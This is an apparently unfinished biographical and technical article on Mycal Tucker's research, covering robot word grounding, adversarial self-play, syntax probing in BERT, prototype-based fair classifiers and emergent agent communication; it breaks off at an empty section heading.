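# Mycal Tucker: from robotics at MIT to safety research at Anthropic

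## Education, warehouse robotics and the start of the doctorate, 2015 to 2020

Mycal Tucker is a computer scientist who trained in robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later turned to research on the safety of AI systems. By August 2025 Tucker was publishing with researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data they used to pretrain language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can therefore write it. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and uses broad data such as text from the internet.

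Tucker first worked on robots that learn new words, then on agents that adopt other agents' signals, then on ways to find out what language models have learned, and finally on what those models should not learn. Tucker did nearly all of this work with co-authors.

Most of the early dates come from two old documents on Tucker's website, a home page and a résumé. A copy of the home page, *Mycal Tucker*, stored in October 2025, still describes Tucker as a graduate student. The text probably dates from around the start of 2022, because Tucker looks back in it on the research of 2021 and mentions a teaching fellowship for 2021–2022. The résumé dates from about 2020, since the newest paper on it came out in January of that year.

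Tucker earned a bachelor's degree from MIT in 2015, with a double major in computer science and aerospace engineering. In September 2016 Tucker earned a Master of Engineering, working in the Robust Robotics Group under Nicholas Roy, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics. From August 2016 to August 2018 Tucker was a software developer at Amazon Robotics, designing algorithms that allocate orders in new types of warehouse. According to Amazon Science's *Watch Amazon's mobile robots in action*, a computer system in Amazon's robotic warehouses chooses which storage pod should supply each item and which orders to process together. Picking more items from each pod reduces congestion among the robots.

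In August 2018, Tucker returned to MIT for a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics, in Julie Shah's Interactive Robotics Group. Shah had worked on robotics for aerospace manufacturing at Boeing before joining the faculty. According to MIT, the group combines artificial intelligence, human factors and systems engineering to build robots with the qualities of good human team members.

### Linking new words to new objects

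The master's thesis concerns the grounding problem in robotics, which is how to connect a phrase such as "the chair" with a particular object in the room. In *DCG-UPUP-Away*, Tucker (2016) identified two assumptions often built into earlier systems: that every word and object in a command had already appeared in the robot's training, and that the object was in view or on the robot's map. Both assumptions fail easily. For example, suppose a robot trained only on chairs is in a room with several chairs and one sofa. If it is told to drive to the sofa, it finds no match for the word and returns nothing, though a person could work out which object the speaker meant.

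Tucker built on the Distributed Correspondence Graph (DCG), a model that Howard, Tellex and Roy had published in 2014. The DCG splits a command into its grammatical phrases and considers many candidate meanings for each one: objects for a noun, regions of space for "to" or "near", goals of motion for a verb. It then estimates, for every pair of phrase and candidate, whether the two correspond:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} \prod_i \prod_j p(\phi_{ij} \mid \gamma_{ij}, \lambda_i, \Phi_{c_i}, \Upsilon)$$

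Here $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th phrase and $\gamma_{ij}$ is its $j$-th candidate meaning. The variable $\phi_{ij}$ records whether the two match, $\Phi_{c_i}$ holds the matches for the phrases nested inside $\lambda_i$, and $\Upsilon$ is the robot's model of its surroundings. Each probability comes from combining yes-or-no features, such as whether the phrase contains "cube" or whether the candidate is a cube, using weights learned in training.

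The extended model keeps this equation but lets its variables take more values, including "unknown object" as a possible meaning. A new feature switches on when the system has not learned a noun, and an image classifier labels an object unknown when no familiar category clearly fits. Tucker then added seven training examples to the existing 40. Each paired a different unfamiliar noun, such as "hammer", "mallet" or "crate", with an unknown object, so the model learned to rely on the noun's unfamiliarity rather than the exact word. It thus learned a process of elimination, which Tucker compared to a pupil's tactics in a multiple-choice vocabulary quiz.

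To handle references to objects out of sight, Tucker added imaginary objects to the robot's model of the room, one for each familiar type and one unknown. If "the sphere" matches an imaginary sphere better than anything visible, the robot turns on the spot and repeats the matching as new objects come into view. Having the robot explore whenever its best match has a low probability would fail in a room with 20 identical cubes, where each cube has only a 5% chance of being the right one.

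Once the robot has matched "sofa" to the sofa, it has the phrase, object and scene it needs for a new training example. It saves snapshots of the object as it approaches, creates a new object type, and retrains both the classifier and the matching model, so the sofa is familiar from then on. A wrong guess can become permanent in the same way. If the robot sees a traffic cone first when somebody asks for a fire hydrant, it will learn to treat cones as fire hydrants, and later retraining will entrench the mistake. As a remedy, Tucker proposed having a person confirm or reject each new example.

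Tucker, Aksaray and colleagues presented the method at a robotics symposium in Chile in 2017, while Tucker was at Amazon, and published it in *Learning Unknown Groundings for Natural Language Interaction with Mobile Robots* (2019). They tested it in ten simulated scenes, with about 87% of the objects outside the robot's initial view. At first, the robot could recognize cubes, spheres and cylinders, but the scenes could also contain cones, fire hydrants, door handles, mailboxes and power drills. Each of the 30 trials had ten consecutive commands, and the robot was retrained whenever it matched a phrase to something unknown.

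Mean accuracy stayed between 70% and 90% across the ten steps. Among the correctly matched commands, the share referring to unknown objects fell from 65.2% at the first step to 12.5% by the end, while the share referring to newly learned objects rose from zero to 50.1%. On a separate set of 100 commands, the original DCG got 30 right, all of which used familiar nouns. Of the 65 commands with unfamiliar nouns, it matched 17 to the wrong object and found no meaning for the other 48.

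The thesis reports an average accuracy of 80% in an experiment of the same size and design, but two details make that figure look a little less general. In most runs people labelled the objects by hand, and accuracy fell somewhat when an automatic classifier labelled them instead. Also, although crowd workers wrote 390 commands for the study, Tucker used only those of a single worker who had followed nearly all the instructions and labelled every scene, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method copes with different people's phrasing. Most failures came from scenes with two unknown objects of the same colour, which the robot had no way to tell apart. These failures also affected later accuracy, which correlated more strongly with the number of object types the robot had learned correctly (0.857) than with the number it had learned rightly or wrongly (0.654).

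The team also ran the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that could recognize a jar and a can but had no concept of a box or a bowl of fruit. When told to move to the box, it drove to the one unknown object in view. When told to move to the fruits, it found nothing suitable, so it rotated until an unknown object appeared and drove there. The demonstration used a handful of objects, and Tucker and colleagues drew their accuracy figures from the simulation alone.

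In the thesis, Tucker imagined two identical robots, one sent to an oil rig and the other to a tobacco shop, which would learn different meanings for the word "pipe". Such learning is useful only if a robot ends up with the same meanings as the people around it. The first paper from the doctorate is about a version of this requirement.

### Learning a convention from a few examples

A social convention here means an arbitrary choice among equally good options that works only if everyone makes the same choice. For example, driving on the right is no better than driving on the left, but a driver has to know which side the locals use.

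Artificial agents often learn by self-play, which means training with copies of themselves or with partners that learn alongside them. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as Go, self-play yields a strategy that no opponent can exploit, if training converges. There is no such guarantee for cooperative tasks, which may have several good but incompatible solutions. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, showed this with ten agents navigating a simulated road grid. Separate training runs settled on different sides of the road. The agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with and lower rewards with agents from an incompatible run. They could not have learned of this problem from their training rewards, which are equally high whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps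 right.

To fix this, they added a small number of observations of the existing group, each pairing a situation with the action an agent took in it. Training then rewarded an agent both for succeeding in self-play and for matching the observed actions.

Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, objected that such pairs may be hard to collect. For a French driver newly arrived in England, a full record of the situation would include the view in every mirror and even the mental workload of the English drivers. The French driver needs none of this and simply sees that the cars stay on the left. Tucker and colleagues therefore added unpaired data: a collection of the group's actions, with no record of what prompted them. Their method, adversarial self-play (ASP), minimises a loss with three terms,

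$$L = L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda_0 L_{\text{paired}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{unpaired}}$$

where $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ set the weight of the observations. The last term is the adversarial one. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the new agent's outputs from those of the existing group, and the new agent's loss falls when the discriminator gets it wrong. The agent thus learns to produce the group's actions in roughly the group's proportions.

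Proportions alone can rule out a great deal. With $S$ equally likely situations and $A$ possible actions there are $A^S$ policies, meaning ways to assign an action to every situation. If the group takes action $k$ in a fraction $p_k$ of situations, the number of policies that fit is

$$\frac{S!}{(p_1S)!\,(p_2S)!\cdots(p_AS)!}$$

With six situations and two actions, there are 64 possible policies, but only 20 use each action three times, and only six use one particular action five times and the other once. So the adversarial term helps most when the group's behaviour is lopsided, and also when there are many situations and few actions. It cannot determine which action fits each situation, so paired examples are needed for that, but a few may be enough once the adversarial term has removed most of the alternatives.

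Tucker and colleagues compared ASP with Lerer and Peysakhovich's method and with plain imitation of the paired examples. In each test they trained a "base" agent with its own convention, then trained a new agent and measured how well the two worked together.

- In a navigation task, a speaker saw where an actor stood and sent it a signal of 128 numbers at each step, and the actor had to move to a fixed target. With two, three or four paired examples, ASP did significantly better than both alternatives over 30 trials. With none or one it had no clear advantage, because the agents could match the overall pattern of signals and still attach them to the wrong positions.
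- The second test used autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. Such a list is a representation, or embedding: the numbers by which a neural network encodes an input internally. Here the representation itself was the convention, and the researchers connected one network's encoder to another's decoder. With 32 paired examples of handwritten digits, the mixed pair rebuilt images almost as well as a network working with its own decoder.
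- In a game for three agents, each had an identity number and had to pull the lever that matched its rank among the three. ASP made fewer errors than either alternative when the researchers compared results with four, six and eight paired examples.

In each of the three settings, there was a number of paired examples at which ASP performed as well as the other methods did with twice as many. The advantage disappears when there are too few pairs to establish what a signal means, or so many that they determine the behaviour on their own. The base agents were all neural networks. Tucker and colleagues suggested that a robot could learn a human partner's habits this way, but they did not test this with people.

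They also warned that if the unpaired collection is too small, the adversarial term pushes the agent towards the few actions in it, even when these are bad. This happened early in development, so they enlarged the collection and lowered the weight of the term. Their ethical worry was that somebody could use the discriminator, which still detects unusual behaviour after training, to single out people who do not act like the majority.

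### Research interests around 2020

On the résumé, Tucker described the doctoral research so far as work on "interpretable/fair AI tools". Interpretability research aims to help people understand what a neural network has learned and how it makes decisions. A list of "ongoing interests" on the same page shows more clearly what Tucker wanted to find out.

One entry is about what neural language models have learned besides producing realistic text, and whether there is evidence that they learn and use linguistic principles. Tucker had taken a course in computational psycholinguistics, which uses computational models to study how people process language. Roger Levy, who later co-wrote research on language models with Tucker, works in this field. He heads MIT's Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory and, according to the university's profile *Roger Levy*, studies the processing and acquisition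 of natural language.

Another entry concerns how agents encode information in the signals they develop among themselves while learning a task, and whether researchers can make those signals understandable to humans. In the self-play paper, Tucker and colleagues had already proposed using an adversarial term to push a network's representations towards forms that people can read. Tucker later worked on agent communication with Noga Zaslavsky, a cognitive scientist who was a postdoctoral fellow at MIT and is now an assistant professor of psychology at New York University. She combines information theory, machine learning and cognitive science to study the principles behind language, learning and reasoning, according to The Transmitter's profile *Noga Zaslavsky*.

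Tucker also asked whether a network that outperforms people at some task could learn a pattern and then teach it to them. In all three publications then on the résumé (the thesis, the symposium paper and the self-play paper), it is the machine that learns.

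## Interpretability research: probes and prototype classifiers, 2021 to 2022

On the résumé of about 2020, Tucker asked whether language models learn linguistic principles and whether they use them. To find out what a model has learned, researchers often train a probe, a small network that predicts a chosen property from the model's representations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning showed that a very simple probe could recover much of a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. But because every sentence has grammatical structure, a model's representations may contain that structure even if the model never uses it.

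Later work suggests that this gap matters in practice. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained syntax probes on 32 models and tested how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Over the whole test set, probe accuracy did not predict how well the models did.

### Changing the parse inside the model

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested for use directly, by altering the representation and watching the output. They worked with parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. Their "distance" probes read how many links separate two words, and their "depth" probe reads how far a word is from the top of the tree. The method has four steps:

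1. Split the model $M$ after layer $k$. The first part turns a sentence $s$ into an embedding, $z_k = M_{k-}(s)$, and the second part turns the embedding into an output, $M_{k+}(z_k)$.
2. Train a probe $f_p$ to read the parse from $z_k$.
3. Pick a valid parse $p$ of the sentence. Starting from $z' = z_k$, adjust the embedding by gradient descent until the probe reads that parse, leaving the probe itself unchanged:

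$$z' \leftarrow z' - \eta\,\nabla_{z'} L\big(f_p(z'),\, p\big)$$

4. Run the remaining layers on $z'$ and compare the output with the original.

Here $L$ is the probe's error and $\eta$ is the step size. The result, $z'$, is a counterfactual embedding, an estimate of what the representation would be if the sentence had the other structure.

The sentence "I saw the boy and the girl ___ tall" can be parsed in two ways. With "were", the speaker saw that both children were tall, and "boy" and "girl" are close together in the syntax tree. With "was", the speaker saw the boy, and the girl was tall, so the path between the two nouns runs through "saw". If BERT uses the features that the probe reads, shifting the embedding towards the first parse should make "were" more likely. If the probe's output changes but BERT's predictions don't, BERT isn't using those features.

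When the researchers intervened on BERT using the best probe, a three-layer distance probe, its predictions changed as expected if it uses syntax. Over 243 sentences of this kind, intervening at any layer from 4 to 21 raised the probability of plural verbs more with the plural parse than with the singular one. The researchers found a similar pattern in sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the parse determines whether an adverb or a word like "she" fits the blank. Interventions with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although it decoded the trees well. The three-layer probe also did better than a linear one, which is evidence against the common advice to keep probes as simple as possible.

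The team then tried a BERT model that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller dataset, to answer questions. The questions had two defensible answers. One example asked who was desperate if "smart women and rich men who were desperate" bribed a judge. The choice of layer affected the answer more than the choice of parse did. The probes still recovered the intended trees from the altered embeddings, so by that measure the intervention had worked. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the model may not use syntax, but said they could not prove it.

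### Syntax stored twice

A year later, Tucker and colleagues including Eisape, Levy, Qian and Shah gave a reason to doubt that negative result in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022). Suppose an embedding contains two identical copies of the parse. A probe needs only one and may learn to ignore the other. Gradient descent then changes only the copy that the probe reads. If the model's later layers read the other copy, the output stays the same, and researchers wrongly conclude that the model does not use syntax.

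To check whether BERT stores syntax redundantly, they estimated the mutual information between each word's depth in the parse tree and the 768 numbers of its embedding at the fourth layer. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They then repeated the estimate for each half of the embedding. In the masked-word model, one half carried 2.2 nats, the other 2.6, and the whole only 2.7. If the halves had carried entirely separate information, the whole would have carried 4.8. In the question-answering model, the halves carried 2.7 and 2.8 nats and the whole carried 2.8, so either half was nearly as informative as the whole.

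The remedy was a "dropout probe". During training, its first layer sets a random selection of the embedding's numbers to zero, and the selection changes with each batch. Because any one copy of the parse may be missing, the probe learns to use all of them. The researchers turn dropout off when they create counterfactual embeddings, and gradient descent then alters every copy.

With these probes, the question-answering model did respond to syntax. In one test, interventions at the second layer shifted its predictions by at most 2% with an ordinary probe and by roughly 20% with one that used a dropout rate of 0.5. The effects were weaker for relative clauses and for sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". Depth probes, which had little effect in 2021, also changed the masked-word model's predictions.

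Besides adding dropout, the team had switched to a smaller BERT model and new test sentences since 2021, and had trained the probes for longer. The longer training alone was enough to give distance probes a small effect on question answering. But the team compared probes with and without dropout on the same model, and dropout made probes slightly worse at reading parses, so greater accuracy cannot explain the larger effects of the probes trained with dropout.

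Redundancy also comes up in more recent work on GPT-2. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four components that link verbs to their subjects. When they forced these components to attend to the wrong noun, the model's preference for the true subject fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, where 0 would mean treating the wrong noun as the subject. One explanation they offer is that the model also stores the subject elsewhere.

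If a model uses syntax, giving it the correct parse should improve its answers. Tucker and colleagues tested this on 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The answer is the cabinet, but changing "was" to "were" makes it the keys. Injecting the correct parse improved the question-answering model's scores without retraining, and dropout probes usually helped more than probes without dropout. On a small validation set, the best score for overlap with the correct answer was 75.8 with dropout and 73.4 without. Someone has to supply the correct parse, which was easy here because the team generated the sentences from templates.

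The results differed for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The team tested two fine-tuned models, one of which had also trained on examples designed to discourage shortcuts. No intervention shifted either model's predictions by more than 1%. The model with the extra training scored 99% on a set of those examples, so high accuracy on a test of syntax is not good evidence that a model uses syntax in a way the probes can detect. But both models answered "entailment" to every prompt in the ambiguity test, which may have made a small effect hard to see.

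### Whether the altered embeddings are realistic

Gradient descent can move an embedding anywhere that satisfies the probe, including to values that no real sentence would produce. This resembles an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. A change in BERT's output might then show that the intervention disrupted the model but reveal little about how it normally works.

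Tucker and colleagues responded to this comparison in 2021. They argued that an attack pushes a model towards a wrong answer, whereas they guided it between valid readings of an ambiguous sentence. They were also looking for changes that affected the probe and the model together, and a mismatch between the two was itself informative. This is a reasonable defence against the idea that the changes damaged the model in general, because such damage would not be expected to favour "were" under one parse and "was" under the other. It does not show that the altered embeddings were normal. In 2022 the team found that the probes with the highest dropout became less helpful when the embeddings were changed the most. They suspected that these embeddings were unlike the model's usual ones and left the matter for further study.

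Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed how causal interventions can mislead researchers. They built a small network in which a standard intervention flips the decision as expected, but only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network normally makes its decision this way. Grant and colleagues also found that three popular intervention methods produced unnatural representations, though they did not test Tucker's method. Many conclusions still hold if the differences from natural representations do not affect the network's later layers.

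Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested this family of methods most directly in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They tried to change BERT's representation of the subject from singular to plural in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". Separately trained probes then measured completeness (whether the subject now read as plural) and selectivity (whether the reading of "keys" stayed the same). No method was reliable in every layer. Gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while a linear method called AlterRep was better in layers 10 to 12. In the last layer, the best gradient method scored 0.89 for completeness but only 0.40 for selectivity, so it also changed much that it should have preserved.

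These results are fairly encouraging for the 2022 findings, since Tucker and colleagues saw their effects mostly in the earlier layers. But Canby and colleagues changed only grammatical number (singular or plural) and kept each embedding within a fixed distance of the original. Changing a whole parse tree may have more side effects.

A newer technique that needs no probe was more reliable than AlterRep and two gradient methods in most of the tests reported in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), on models that included Llama 3 8B. Some researchers now also check how far an intervention moves a model from its normal state. For example, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered representations in Google's Gemma 3 stayed within the range of natural variation between inputs. Tucker and colleagues reported no such check. Interventions of any kind are still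 uncommon in the study of syntax. In *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda reviewed 337 papers and found interventions in 19% of them.

### The 2022 statement on ethics

In a statement at the end of the dropout paper, Tucker and four co-authors wrote that "causal analysis of models is a powerful tool towards more ethical AI". They hoped their probes would help regulators, ethicists and the public inspect AI systems, and that injecting information would give people another way to control a model's behaviour.

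They also warned that someone could find that a model relies on a gender stereotype and present this as evidence that the stereotype is true, when the model has probably just absorbed a bias from its data. Not everyone can benefit from the method, because it requires access to the model's internals and a thorough analysis takes a lot of computing power.

### Arranging concepts with prototypes

A probe examines a model that somebody has already trained. Tucker and Shah (2022), in *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, wanted people to be able to control how a network relates its concepts while it is still learning them. Their design, the concept subspace network (CSN), builds on earlier classifiers that use prototypes. A prototype is a learned point in a network's representation space that stands for a class, such as "dog". (In other work Tucker used prototypes as word-like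 tokens for communication between agents.)

The network encodes an input as a point $z$ and compares it with the prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_k$. The closer a prototype, the more probable its class:

$$P(i \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - p_i\rVert^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2}}$$

A decoder can turn a prototype back into an image or a movement, so people can see what the network compares an input to.

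Each concept has its own set of prototypes, and these define a subspace: a line for two prototypes, usually a plane for three, and so on. Only the position of $z$ within the subspace affects the classification, because any distance at right angles to it adds the same amount to every squared distance. Tucker and Shah measure the relationship between two concepts by the alignment of their subspaces,

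$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,\,j} (u_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the other. For two lines this is the squared cosine of the angle between them: 0 if they are perpendicular, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 1 if they are parallel. (In higher dimensions the maximum is lower. Two identical planes score 0.5.) The training loss can penalise alignment or reward it.

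Perpendicular subspaces suit fair classification, where a prediction should not depend on a protected attribute. If the line for credit risk is perpendicular to the line for age, moving an applicant's encoding from "younger" to "older" does not change its position on the credit-risk line. For hierarchical classification, parallel subspaces are a better fit. The step from "pug" to "toucan" should point the same way as the step from "dog" to "bird", so that evidence for a toucan is also evidence for a bird.

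Right angles alone do not guarantee fairness, since older applicants could still cluster at one end of the credit line. Tucker and Shah therefore added a term that pushes encodings towards the same bell-shaped distribution around each prototype, in the directions outside that concept's own subspace. To check the result, they adapted the 2021 probing method, moving an encoding to change one prediction and measuring how much the other changed. On German credit data, the ratio was 0.00 with the alignment penalty and 0.13 with neither term.

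They compared the network with four methods designed specifically for fairness. The task is to predict income without regard to sex on the Adult data, and credit risk without regard to age on the German data. Disparate impact compares the groups' rates of favourable predictions, with 1 meaning equal rates. Demographic disparity measures the gap between groups, so lower is better.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: disparate impact | Adult: disparity | German: accuracy | German: disparate impact | German: disparity |
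|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSN | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial purging | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| FR-Train | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein fair classification | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The CSN roughly matches the specialised methods. On the Adult data, adversarial purging was a little fairer than the CSN at the same accuracy. On the German data, the CSN had the best disparate impact, but its lead over adversarial purging was smaller than the variation between runs. Even a random baseline reached an accuracy of 0.70 on that data.

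The advantage was clearer for hierarchies. CIFAR100 contains images in 100 classes, which form 20 larger groups. The CSN identified the exact class 76% of the time, compared with 71% for an earlier hierarchical prototype network, and its errors were less severe on average. A CSN with no hierarchy also reached 76%, so the two-level grouping did not itself raise accuracy. With a five-level hierarchy, the CSN's accuracy rose to 78%, while the best-known prototype method it was compared with reached 76%.

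The last experiment combined both arrangements in one network and returned to robots working near people. Eight volunteers each reached towards one of eight holes to insert a bolt, and the network had to predict the hole from one second of hand movement. Without constraints it was right 81% of the time, but a trained network could also identify the volunteer with over 60% accuracy, which is a privacy problem. Making the subspaces for hole and volunteer perpendicular cut the accuracy for holes to 41%. Adding a parallel subspace for "left" and "right" made the errors less severe and kept most of the gain in fairness, but accuracy rose only to 55%, still a large loss for a robot that has to avoid somebody's arm.

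Tucker and Shah warned that people could use the same controls to impose harmful relationships between concepts. They also thought that reducing people to prototypes could be a problem in itself, so they avoided COMPAS, a widely used data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

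## Communication between agents and people, 2021 to the end of the doctorate

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop among themselves while learning a shared task. In the self-play paper of 2020, a new agent had to adopt the signals of an existing group. From 2021, Tucker and several groups of co-authors studied how such signals form and whether people and agents could use them to understand each other.

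A typical experiment is a game for two agents. The speaker sees which of several landmarks is the target and sends a signal to the listener, who doesn't know which one it is. Both agents get a larger reward the closer the listener gets to the target. The signals mean nothing at first. If the speaker sends signal 3 for the left-hand landmark and the listener happens to go left, the reward makes both choices more likely next time, and over thousands of rounds signal 3 comes to mean "left".

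Researchers who want word-like signals often use one-hot tokens, which are lists of numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. A set of three would be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and any two are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The token for "cat" is therefore as far from "dog" as it is from "truck", and an agent that has learned nine tokens can't infer anything about a tenth from its position.

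### Tokens with learned positions

Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, let the agents learn where their tokens lie. The speaker's network still picks one token from a fixed set, as a one-hot vector $d$, but then multiplies it by a matrix $T$ that training adjusts:

$$t = d\,T$$

Each row of $T$ is one token. The team called these tokens prototypes, like the class prototypes in the concept subspace network.

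The team proved that one-hot tokens are at least a local optimum for a channel that adds random noise to each message, if every token is equally common, every mistake reduces the reward equally, and there are as many tokens as numbers in a message. Outside those conditions, other tokens can do better. Suppose there are three tokens and confusing the first two doesn't reduce the reward. Giving both of them the vector (1, 1, 0) increases their distance from the third, (0, 0, 1), from $\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{3}$. In simulations this raised the average reward from 0.91 to 0.96.

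The same thing happened in a game with nine landmarks in three tight clusters, where going to a neighbour of the correct landmark lowers the reward only slightly. Rewards are negative because they penalise distance, so scores closer to zero are better. With noise added during training, agents with learned tokens scored -100 and one-hot agents scored -132. The tokens for neighbouring landmarks had moved together, which left more space between the clusters. Without noise, the scores were almost equal, at -65 and -66. When each message had three numbers, one-hot agents had three tokens for nine landmarks and scored -96, while agents with nine learned tokens scored -60.

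Learned tokens gave no advantage when the landmarks appeared at random locations. Agents that could send any real numbers scored -97.8, against -111.8 for one-hot tokens and -113.6 for learned ones, because a small vocabulary has too few tokens to represent every point on a map. But the learned tokens did allow some interpolation. When the researchers sent an agent the average of two tokens, it often went to a point midway between the places those tokens stood for.

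The team then ran two experiments with crowd workers, using photographs from ten classes (six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle). In the first, people took the speaker's role. The researchers trained agents on eight of the classes, with tokens fixed in advance to compressed language-model embeddings of the class names. They then asked 51 people to describe photographs in their own words and sent embeddings of the descriptions to the listener agents, which had to choose between two images. The listeners chose correctly 70% of the time for familiar classes, close to the 73% achieved by agents trained with continuous signals. For the two classes missing from training, their accuracy was only 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. One-hot agents could not be tested this way because their vocabulary cannot represent new descriptions.

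In the second experiment, people were the listeners. They saw a map of ten tokens with eight labelled, one hidden and one shown without a label, and chose which of two images the unlabelled token referred to. Across five trained models they were right 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a map made from language-model embeddings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). One of the five models had failed to train properly, and its users scored 49%. The difference is significant without that model, but the researchers excluded it after seeing the results. The task was also fairly easy, because the choice was always between an animal and a vehicle, so participants only had to see which group the token was nearer to.

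### Utility, informativeness and complexity

Agents that learn only from reward tend to develop signals that suit one task. A person who knows the word "blue" can use it to find a blue cup or to avoid a blue box. Tucker, Shah, Levy and Zaslavsky looked for a way to train agents towards signals with this kind of general meaning. They described it in a workshop paper, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022), and at greater length in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference the same year. Training balances three quantities:

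- Utility is how well the team performs its task.
- Informativeness is how well a listener can reconstruct what the speaker saw, whatever the task.
- Complexity is how many bits of information the signal carries about what the speaker saw.

Informativeness and complexity come from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while keeping the information that matters. In 2018 Zaslavsky and three co-authors had found that colour words in many languages come close to the best possible trade-off between the two. The agents maximise

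$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[U(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat{x}_c\rVert^2\big] \;-\; \lambda_C\, I(x;c)$$

where $x$ is the speaker's input, $c$ the token it sends, $y$ the listener's action and $\hat{x}_c$ the reconstruction of the input from the token. $I(x;c)$ is the mutual information between input and token, and the three weights set the price of each quantity.

The method for training such agents is the Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck (VQ-VIB). For each input, the speaker's network produces the centre and width of a normal distribution in the token space. The speaker draws a random point from this distribution and sends the nearest token, so it may name the same colour differently on different occasions, as people do with a shade between blue and green. Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so training penalises an upper bound on it, which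 measures how far each distribution departs from a standard one centred on zero. A higher $\lambda_C$ makes the distributions for different inputs overlap more, so the token reveals less about the input and some tokens fall out of use.

An invented example shows why similar colours merge first. Suppose yellow, orange, green and blue are equally common. If each has its own word, a signal carries 2 bits. If yellow and orange share a word, that word is used half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, so a signal carries 1.5 bits on average.

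Now suppose yellow and orange are 2 units apart in colour space. On receiving the shared word, the listener reconstructs the midpoint, which is 1 unit from either colour. The squared error is 1 for half of all signals, so the average rises by 0.5. Utility falls too. If the listener has to pick the target from two different colours, one pairing in six is yellow with orange, and the listener guesses wrong half the time, which lowers accuracy by 1/12, or about 0.08. With $\lambda_U$ and $\lambda_I$ both set to 1, merging pays when

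$$0.5\,\lambda_C > 0.5 + 0.08$$

that is, when $\lambda_C$ exceeds about 1.17. If yellow and blue are 6 units apart, merging them adds 4.5 to the average error and pays only when $\lambda_C$ exceeds about 9.17.

In the workshop paper's experiments, the speaker saw one of 330 colour chips from the World Color Survey, a collection of colour-naming data from 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, and the listener had to tell that colour from another. "Yellow" and "orange" merged as the researchers raised $\lambda_C$, while the game and the number of available tokens stayed the same.

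VQ-VIB also tended to place tokens for similar colours closer together. The researchers compared the distance between pairs of tokens with the distance between the matching colours in a colour space designed to follow human perception. The correlation ($r^2$) was 0.97 for VQ-VIB and 0.76 for one-hot tokens. One-hot tokens are all equally far apart, so the 0.76 presumably comes from including pairs of colours that share a token, for which the token distance is zero.

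For each of the 110 languages, Tucker and colleagues then found the agent whose colour naming was most similar, using a measure on which lower scores mean a closer match. The average score was 0.16 for both VQ-VIB and one-hot agents trained on the three-part objective, and 0.42 for VQ-VIB agents trained on utility alone. The resemblance to human languages therefore came from the objective and did not depend on learned tokens. However, VQ-VIB agents did better at the task than one-hot agents for the same complexity.

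Two features of the test make the match with human languages less surprising. The agents saw no human colour words, but they saw colours in a space based on human perception, with frequencies estimated from human data. The researchers also varied the penalty for complexity, which produced many naming systems, so they could match each human language to the closest one. Training on utility alone produced only a narrow range.

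When the researchers increased the vocabulary from 9 tokens to 100 in the game with random locations, VQ-VIB agents performed nearly as well as agents with continuous signals, while the other discrete methods gained much less. Penalizing poor reconstruction more heavily made agents learn faster and do better at the task. In a second workshop paper of 2022, *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, the same four researchers found that the heavier penalty also helped agents handle harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

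### Letting people choose the level of detail

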